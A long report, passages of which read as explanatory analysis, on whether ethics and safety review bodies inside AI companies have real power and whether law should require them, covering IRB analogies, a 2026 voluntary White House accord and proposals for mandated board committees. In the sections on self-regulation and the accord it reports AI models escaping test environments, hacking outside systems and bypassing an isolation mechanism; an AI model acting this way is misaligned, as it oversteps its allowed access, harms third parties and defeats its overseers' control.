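# Ethical review bodies inside AI companies: whether they have real power and whether the law should require them

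## What these review bodies are and what counts as power

Companies that develop artificial intelligence have set up ethics boards, review committees, safety committees and trusts. In this report, a review body is any group whose job is to judge a company's AI research, products or customers on ethical or safety grounds. People have asked since these bodies first appeared whether they change what companies do and whether the law should require companies to have them. These are separate questions, because a law can create a committee and specify its rights, and the committee may still not affect any decision.

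The right to approve releases gives a review body little power if a company can release a model without first submitting it for review. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship model, in India without that approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Windows Central. One of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee, after a board meeting that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same sequence of events at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

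### Four kinds of body

Writers on the subject use "ethics board" loosely. In April 2023 Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, took it to mean "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers groups with very different places in a company. It helps to separate four:

- An advisory board consists usually of outsiders, and management may ignore its advice. Axon, which makes Tasers, had one for policing technology.
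- An internal review committee consists of employees, sits under management and examines particular projects or releases. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an Institutional Review Committee that Schuett and colleagues credit with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.
- A board committee is a committee of the company's directors, with powers that come from the full board, the company's charter or an agreement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example.
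- An outside assessor is an auditor or evaluator that is not part of the company, whoever pays for the work. Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body, is one.

Some bodies have features of more than one of these kinds. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Both bodies are separate from management, although the companies created them.

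Two legal forms from outside AI also come up often. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve certain research on human subjects before it begins. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

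OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic both have this second form. Both are also frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes define frontier developers by computing power and sometimes by revenue. The public benefit form puts a duty on directors but doesn't create a reviewer, and few people can enforce the duty. In Delaware, plaintiffs suing to enforce it must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A director who made an informed and disinterested decision will normally win.

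### How a review runs

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy that the company has since revised, is a useful example because it named someone for almost every stage. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a Preparedness Team scored each model in four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, influence on people's beliefs, and operation without human supervision. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appointed for one-year terms, reviewed the scores and recommended what to do. The chief executive made the decision and could override the group, but the directors could overrule the chief executive.

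Before any of that can start, somebody has to decide that a project needs review. For research on human subjects, the rules on this are fairly strict. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires investigators to get an IRB's approval even for changes to a study already under way, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a subject. Inside a company, the decision can depend on what one person says another told them. *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, by Al-Sibai, relays an account from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. According to the book, Altman wrote that a company lawyer had said a ChatGPT product needed no safety review, but the lawyer denied this when the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, asked.

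Power also depends on information, and reviewers mostly work from what the project's owners give them. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said that its leadership would brief the Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety staff. An IRB, by contrast, must have a procedure for identifying projects that need verification from sources other than the investigators, and it may observe the research itself or send a third party to do so.

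An IRB decides by a majority of the members present at a meeting. In AI companies, executives have often kept the decision, while reviewers advise them or are told about it. Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) chose to deploy a model, they would share the decision with the directors and the trust "before moving forward". The policy therefore gave the trust notice of the decision but no vote on it.

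An override is a decision by management to go ahead against a review body's finding. OpenAI's 2023 framework expressly allowed overrides. The rule on human subjects prohibits them. Officials of a university or hospital may reject a study that the institutional review board (IRB) has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule, eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, has the same restriction.

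Last, the review body reports its decision. An IRB must send its decision to the investigator and the institution in writing, with reasons if it refuses, and must promptly report any suspension of a study to the head of the federal department or agency. Inside a company, reporting can fail even when the reviewers have done their work. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which also draws on Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that the board had approved only one.

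### Design choices and formal power

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process (including whether its decisions bind the company) and resources.

An ethics board might advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help with risk assessments, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles or take reports from whistleblowers. The issues a body may consider matter as much as how firmly it may act. An IRB has a strong veto over a study, but under the federal rule it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings, such as effects on public policy. In AI research, those effects are often the main concern.

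A review body can be part of the company or a separate entity tied to it by contract. Insiders can find things out more easily, but management can also dismiss them more easily. A contract offers some protection, but a company that breaks one usually owes only compensation, whereas rights set out in the charter or attached to a special class of shares are generally enforceable. The main questions about membership are who appoints and removes members and how many hours they work. Resources include money, staff, information and access to outside experts, and a company that funds a body year by year can use that funding to influence it.

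Adding a reviewer also carries risk. Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may assess dangers less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to catch them. This would be worst where the board can do only a quick sanity check.

Together these choices determine a body's formal power, meaning what the written rules let it do. The levels of formal power, roughly from weakest to strongest, are as follows.

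| Power | What the rules let the body do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give a view before a decision | Anthropic's trust, on changes to the company's safety policy (2025) |
| To see documents | Read test results and risk reports | Anthropic's directors, who received reports on capabilities and safeguards (2025) |
| To escalate | Take a matter past management to the directors | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (2023) |
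| To delay | Hold a release until the company meets a condition | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (from September 2024) |
| To forbid | Refuse a project outright | An IRB |
| To appoint or remove directors | Change who governs the company | Anthropic's trust |

Stop power is the right to delay, halt or forbid a project or release without management's consent. If a committee can delay a release until it decides that its safety concerns have been met, it can delay the release forever, which amounts to forbidding it. A body's power can also change over time. When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May, the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. By September, it could delay a release and Altman had left.

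A body can hold a power near the bottom of the table without holding those above it, and vice versa. Anthropic's trust could elect directors, but under the 2025 policy it received only notice of a deployment. Choosing directors is a large power, but it works too slowly to be of much use against a release planned for next week.

### Four tests of effective power

Effective power is how much a review body affects decisions in practice, which can differ from its formal power. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions", and attribute the difference to information.

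In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, and at the start neither knows what any of them is worth. By spending effort, the superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who has found out picks the project she likes best. One who has not found out accepts the subordinate's proposal, since choosing blindly could be disastrous and the proposal is, on average, of some value to her. Her expected payoff is

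*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her investigation*,

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her as well. The subordinate's choice goes through with probability *(1 − E)·e*. Suppose a safety committee manages to understand one project in ten and the project teams understand theirs nine times in ten. The teams then get their way in 81 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9), although the committee has the right to reverse every one of them.

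The fit with ethics review is imperfect. The uninformed superior says yes because she expects to gain from the proposal, but a reviewer who looks only at harm may have no such expectation. Whether an uninformed reviewer approves by default also depends on the rules. An IRB may approve a study only after determining that it meets a list of criteria, such as minimising risks to subjects, so an IRB that lacks the information to decide ought to refuse. Most company bodies have no such requirement.

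The first test is therefore whether the body hears of a project in time and can check what it hears. According to Silicon UK, Toner has said that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. No voting rule could have helped them review a release they didn't know about. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency both shift control towards subordinates. They mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and by then have little choice but to approve it.

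The second test is independence, meaning whether members can disagree with management without risking a job, a fee or a seat. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group owed their one-year appointments to the executive whose plans they reviewed. An IRB must have at least one member with no tie to the institution, and members with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it. These safeguards are modest, because all the other members, of whom there must be at least four, can be employees.

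The third test is authority, meaning whether the people running a project act on the body's findings. An advisory board with no formal power can have authority if executives trust its members, and even a committee with stop power can lack it. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls it "ethics suppression" when oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. The more familiar charge is ethics washing, which means using ethics bodies or principles to look responsible, or to ward off regulation, without changing conduct. Suppression doesn't require that motive. A company may set up a committee in good faith and then shorten its release cycle until the committee has no time to deliberate. Frimpong finds weakened authority and pressure to deploy at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but the study relies on governance documents, public statements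 and reports, which can suggest a pattern without establishing that competition caused it.

The fourth test is what happens to management when it overrides the review body. For an advisory board, the only sanctions may be publicity and the resignation of its members. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the directors could reverse the chief executive's decision if they knew about it. An institution that defies its IRB faces a report to a federal agency.

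These tests can conflict. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may communicate less when the superior has the right to decide, for fear of how the superior will use the information, though the same right can encourage communication when their aims are close. A veto might therefore give a review body more formal power but leave it less informed, so a law requiring such a body would need to address the flow of information separately.

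### Why a count of vetoes is a poor measure

Outsiders often cannot find out how many times a body has said no, which would be an imperfect measure of its effective power. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

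Even a complete count of vetoes would be hard to interpret. If a committee has reviewed fifty releases and stopped none, it may simply approve whatever it receives. Or it may have a good deal of influence, because engineers know its standards, fix the obvious problems before review and drop the projects that would fail. A high count is ambiguous too, since it may mean that teams ignore the committee until the last moment.

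An IRB can also require modifications to a study instead of approving or refusing it outright, so a count of refusals misses every study that modifications made safer. A single experienced member may approve minor changes and some minimal-risk research on the board's behalf, but only the full review procedure can produce a refusal. Such a rule can be expected to produce few refusals, whatever the quality of the review.

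Better evidence comes from comparing what a company planned before a review with what it did afterwards, especially when reviewers and management disagreed. IRBs must keep minutes that record the votes, the basis for requiring changes and a summary of disputed issues. AI companies seldom publish anything similar. Outsiders rely mostly on leaks, court testimony and resignations, which tend to reveal failures, and on company announcements, which tend to report successes. They are unlikely to hear about a project that a team quietly abandoned after a reviewer's warning.

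## The case for leaving review to the companies

Most opponents of a legal requirement think that companies should review their own research and products, and that a law prescribing how would make the review slower or worse. In late 2026 this was broadly US government policy. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, also favours light regulation, though its analyst Juan Londono thinks the accord leaves questions unanswered.

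### Insiders know the systems

The people who train a model have its test results and can ask the engineers who built it about anything odd. They can also change the model or hold it back before anyone outside the company uses it. An official would first have to get this information from the company. Trump made a version of this argument after the signing, when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

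In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves whatever a subordinate proposes. An outside reviewer with little access to a company's systems could end up in the same position, which gives some support to leaving review to the companies. Project teams may also be franker with colleagues than with an official who can fine their employer.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for leaving review to the companies, but companies did disclose alarming behaviour by their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. Without the companies' records, outsiders would have struggled to work out what had happened.

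But knowing about a danger didn't always lead to action. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the staff who raised the concerns had the knowledge and time that this argument relies on. A review body would have helped only if it had heard the warnings and could have made the executives act on them.

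### Rules age, and committees can become paperwork

Congress can take years to pass a law, while companies release new models every few months. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters after the White House meeting that technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House task force report.

A law that listed the tests a company must run might become outdated as models change. A company can rewrite its own policy much faster, as OpenAI has done with its Preparedness Framework. This argument is weaker against a law that only requires a review body and gives it certain rights, because the right to see test results or delay a release is as useful for next year's model as for this year's. A company can also loosen its own policy as quickly as it can tighten it.

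Another objection is that a required committee invites box-ticking. A company that wants advice has a reason to bring its committee hard questions, but one that sets up a committee because the law demands it mainly needs proof that the committee met. Inspectors can check membership, minutes and signatures, but they can't easily check whether anyone considered the project carefully, so the company will tend to put its effort into the paperwork. Critics of IRBs make a related complaint about the burden on researchers. A committee that meets without doing serious review could even do harm if, as Schuett and colleagues warn, other teams come to rely on it.

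All of this is plausible, but it applies to voluntary committees too. Critics first made the charge of ethics washing against bodies that companies had set up by choice. The useful comparison is between the committees a mandate would produce and what the same companies would do without the mandate. The rules might make committees worse at companies that would have had good ones anyway, but even a mediocre committee could be an improvement at companies that would otherwise have none.

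### Who pays for a mandate

Much of the cost of a review body doesn't depend on the company's size. Suppose a committee that satisfies the law costs $2 million a year, including staff and outside advice. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $10 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it would burden small competitors more.

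Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies, as they do when they limit a statute to frontier developers. The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that would cover every company using AI.

Costs also rise when several governments each write their own rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) points to how the United States handled earlier digital technologies and calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". If three states each required a differently composed committee, a company might have to run three committees or design one that meets the strictest rule on every point. This is an objection to having many mandates, though, and Londono's remedy is a single federal statute that overrides the states.

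At least one frontier developer has proposed something similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a company blueprint that would write recent and pending safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar states from setting different rules. So some companies would apparently accept legal duties in return for having only one set.

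*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), also by Londono, argues that the government's power to sanction frontier companies has few clear limits and that this puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The same concern might apply to review bodies, because a regulator that can declare a company's committee inadequate could use that threat to get something unrelated, such as a change in what a chatbot will say about politics. The danger is greater if officials judge the quality of a committee's decisions than if they only check that the committee exists and has the powers the law lists.

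### Liability and reputation as alternatives

A company that must pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to prevent it, and it can choose how, whether by setting up a committee, testing more or dropping the product. A mandate would impose one method on every company. This is probably the best argument against requiring review bodies, because liability is another way to reach the same goal.

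It depends on how much the company expects to pay. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, and the accident would do harm worth *H*. For society, the precaution is worth taking if

*c < d·H*.

A company that looks only at its own finances will take it if

*c < d·q·M*,

where *q* is the chance that a court makes the company pay and *M* is the amount it would then pay, which can't exceed what the company has. The two conditions agree only if *q·M* is close to *H*.

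For example, say a month of extra review costs $10 million and cuts the risk of a $50 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is $50 million, so the review is worth doing. But if the company could pay for the full damage and sees only a one in ten chance of having to, its own expected benefit is $5 million, and it will skip the review.

In 2026 nobody could estimate *q* with much confidence. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply to harms from chatbots. OpenAI faced a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated a California computer fraud law, and argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously. Companies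 won't be able to estimate their legal exposure reliably until courts settle such questions.

Duball adds that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, which weakens it as an alternative to legislation. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants both liability and regulation. Liability may also discourage candid review. A reviewer's memo warning of a danger can help the company prevent an accident, but plaintiffs can use it if one happens, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write it.

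Reputation is the other motive. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

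How much this hurts a company is less clear. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which may be a sign of pressure. Yet Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company's reputation also suffers only from what people find out, so it can ignore a reviewer's warning without damage to its reputation if nothing goes wrong and nobody leaks the warning.

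### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The accord is the fullest attempt so far to put this position into practice. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. An executive order in June had already taken a similar approach. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order allowed security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks only if the companies agreed, and it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

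Six people signed alongside Trump. Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google, while OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

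1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
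4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

On paper this is a fairly complete system of review, with a board committee, an outside assessor and employees, but none of its four layers is explicitly given the power to stop a release. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, and a determined committee might take that as grounds to delay a release. The signatories didn't say what it may do if management disagrees.

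They also did not provide for enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When reporters asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Those agencies would act after the fact, and none is responsible for checking whether a company's board committee has met.

How much the accord changes also depends on what the companies were doing before. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six had already adopted several of the practices, and that these don't always work. OpenAI, for example, had a board committee on safety two years before it promised to have one. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism that OpenAI built to isolate it from the web.

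The accord's supporters disagree about where it should lead. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. On that view, self-regulation is a trial period in which companies work out what a sensible law would contain.

Washington has sought voluntary commitments from AI companies before. In the Biden White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. According to the UK government, 16 companies meeting in Seoul in May 2024 promised "accountable governance structures" and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently mitigate its risks. The 2026 accord is more specific about who should do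 the reviewing, but it covers fewer companies, all of them American, and none of its four layers includes a promise like the one made in Seoul to hold a model back.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. In October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force initially told the companies that they should report incidents and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

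The task force met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now replacing xAI, and agreed on a timetable. The commitments below are from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must finish |
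| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check compliance with the accord | What happens if the committee finds a failure or doesn't meet |

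*Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that the companies must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of December.

Dates make a difference because reputation puts more pressure on a company when there is a specific promise to measure it against. On 1 January, journalists can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without an answer will look bad. The news outlet Semafor, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord.

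However, the wording is weakest on the board committees. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to forming a team and hiring an auditor, but says only that each "will aim to" have its committee meet. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

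The sequence is also a little odd. The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees may then review compliance on the day those standards are due, when there will be hardly any record to review. A first meeting could still help set an agenda, but it can't show much about whether the controls work.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the pact leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. They can also choose the auditor, which raises doubts about the auditor's independence.

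Even Cato, whose support for the framework is qualified, does not argue for having no law at all. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the framework in many ways a positive step but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Londono's other writing that autumn raises two questions that would need legislation because a voluntary pact can't settle them: what limits apply when the government punishes an AI company, and whether federal law should replace the states' separate rules. In November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) urged Congress to pass light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

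### Restraint in a race

The case for leaving review to the companies is weakest when careful review would make a company lose its lead. Suppose two companies each have a model ready to release, and reviewers at both want another month of tests. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it falls behind.

Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both wait, 1 if both release, and 0 if they wait alone. Their best choice then depends on the value of releasing alone. If that is 2, a company that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because 3 is more than 2. The only obstacle is mistrust, which a shared standard with public dates can reduce. If the value of releasing alone is 5, each company does better by releasing no matter what its rival does, and a shared standard without penalties won't change that.

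Defenders of the accord can argue that the industry is in the first situation. Several of its leaders had called for slower development before the White House meeting, which suggests that they would rather wait together than race. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one", and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Liability also helps, because a company that expects to pay for an accident gains less from releasing early. The most persuasive version of the case is that common standards, liability and public scrutiny together might make restraint commercially viable without a mandate.

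Companies' record gives some reason to doubt self-regulation. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that competition makes safety decisions under self-regulation "reactive and strategic". It cites Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model and its testing, despite a commitment to report such information publicly. Publishing a document costs a company much less than delaying a product, so if it fails to publish, it's hard to be confident that it would delay a product when it had promised to.

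Rivals also need to see what each other is doing in order to trust each other. The same paper points out that companies essentially report to their own internal bodies, as DeepMind does with its AGI Safety Council. External auditors could help, but only if they share enough of their findings to convince competitors.

The accord also covers only its signatories. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company, so a signatory that waits may fall behind a company that made no such promise. A US law would have a similar problem with developers abroad, although it could bind Microsoft and Amazon.

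## The case for requiring an internal review body by law

Instead of a voluntary accord, some people want a law that obliges AI companies to have an internal review body. Their argument has four steps:

1. Management can ignore, starve or dissolve a review body that it created. An executive can launch a product without telling the committee, cut its budget or close it, usually without breaking any rule.
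2. A company has trouble giving up that freedom for good. It can write a committee's rights into its charter, but directors and shareholders can amend the charter when those rights become expensive. The companies that most need a committee are probably also the least likely to bind themselves.
3. A law takes the choice away from the company, and from its rivals at the same time.
4. People inside the company still know the most about its models, so the body should stay inside.

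A legal requirement would apply to rival companies, which matters because they are racing each other to release AI systems. If two rivals each have a committee that can stop a release, both may have to wait, but only if both committees see the danger.

These steps establish only that management couldn't get rid of a required committee, not that the committee would do good work. China already has a rule of this kind. Fortune (2022) cites a Brookings survey in which around 66 percent of people thought every company should have an AI review board, though that isn't quite the same as wanting the law to require one.

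### A safety committee of the board

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) proposes amending state corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee's three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories or private companies. They would keep up with the risks, with help from experts inside and outside the company. They would also recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits, and set up a structure for holding management to the framework.

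The article doesn't say which companies would count as AI start-ups under the law. Its case studies are OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so Fan and Nguyen presumably have companies like these in mind. Read literally, the rule would also cover a ten-person firm that sells scheduling software, and would exclude Google and Meta.

Fan and Nguyen use listed companies' audit, pay and director nomination committees as a precedent. But the federal regulation they cite only requires a company to disclose whether it has these committees and to identify any member who isn't independent. The requirement to have them comes mostly from stock exchanges' listing rules. A similar disclosure rule for AI safety committees might be easier to pass than a mandate, and it would at least show which companies have none.

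The evidence for the proposal comes largely from OpenAI, where a nonprofit controlled the company that sold the products. Dario and Daniela Amodei left in 2020 over safety concerns and started Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Several other employees who worked on safety or spoke up about it had left in the six months before the two resigned. Fan and Nguyen infer that the nonprofit structure was ineffective.

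The resignations are decent evidence that safety staff thought management wasn't listening, but weaker evidence that a committee would have helped. OpenAI's directors already had more power than the proposed committee would have, and they used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days he was back, with a reconstituted board. A committee of three directors that could only make recommendations seems unlikely to have held out longer.

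But a committee might have helped earlier. When the directors dismissed Altman, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A committee that had spent a year collecting test results and recording disputes could have given the directors something more specific to show the staff.

### Review boards and internal auditors

Ashley Moses, writing for Peaceful Science in 2021, proposed that the government require companies to get approval from an institutional review board before bringing a new AI product into use. Local boards made up of AI experts and community members would decide whether to give it.

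Copying the IRB exactly would leave out much of what worries people about AI. Many IRBs decline to review AI research because it studies algorithms, not human subjects, and the federal rule discourages them from considering long-range effects. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, drew on a wider set of models, including the committees that review animal experiments and the biosafety committees that oversee hazardous biological work. Biosafety committees may be the better fit, since a laboratory leak endangers people who never agreed to take part in the research.

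These proposals also differ on authority. IEEE, an engineers' association, drew on a 2021 proposal by Reid Blackman for IRBs inside companies. It recommends at least one outside member and a review before development begins, but lets the company decide how much authority the board has, which a statute would have to specify.

Some organisations already have a similar body, called an algorithm review board. For *Investigating algorithm review boards for organizational responsible artificial intelligence governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 technical staff at various organisations and found that health organisations made extensive use of these boards, which were already known in finance. They conclude that institutional review boards alone are not enough. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common algorithm review boards are, but they suggest that a legal requirement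 could build on existing practice.

A third group of proposals concerns internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as a team that evaluates a company's risk management and reports directly to the board rather than to senior management. Internal auditors check whether the people and procedures behind model release decisions are effective, but don't make those decisions themselves. In Schuett's account, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

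Suppose a company's safety policy commits it to pause if its safeguards are too weak for a new model. A pause would be very costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude the safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether anybody seriously considered that the safeguards might be inadequate. They could also take reports from whistleblowers.

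Schuett thinks companies shouldn't "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary, but says only that it may require companies to have an internal audit function. One reason for this caution is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Another is that few people know both auditing and AI.

Speed is another problem. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that major models came out roughly every 110 days, so a team that audited once a year would miss two or three releases between audits. They suggest auditing different things at different rates. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest and disrupt releases. Audits of governance, including release approvals and overrides, are less disruptive and stay valid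 for longer. Governance audits would be especially useful to a review body because they could reveal that a team had released something without consulting the body.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University runs a compulsory review of AI research, imposed by a funder rather than by law. Since 2020, its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has withheld grant money until a project has been through the Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021).

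Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how the project's design will reduce them. The organisers added the requirement for this explanation because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first chooses which proposals it wants to fund, based on scientific merit. At least two members of a faculty panel, which has included philosophers, doctors and computer scientists, then read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the projects that worry it most and decides which applicants must respond to its criticisms before it will recommend funding. The institute makes the final decision, so the panel cannot block a project itself.

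In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to do more work, and eventually supported every project. Some of the projects changed along the way:

- One team was building AI tutors. When the panel asked whether they would displace teachers, the researchers committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.
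- Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work and had promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of discussion, it agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project. This is an improvement, but it wouldn't prevent an employer from misusing the technology.

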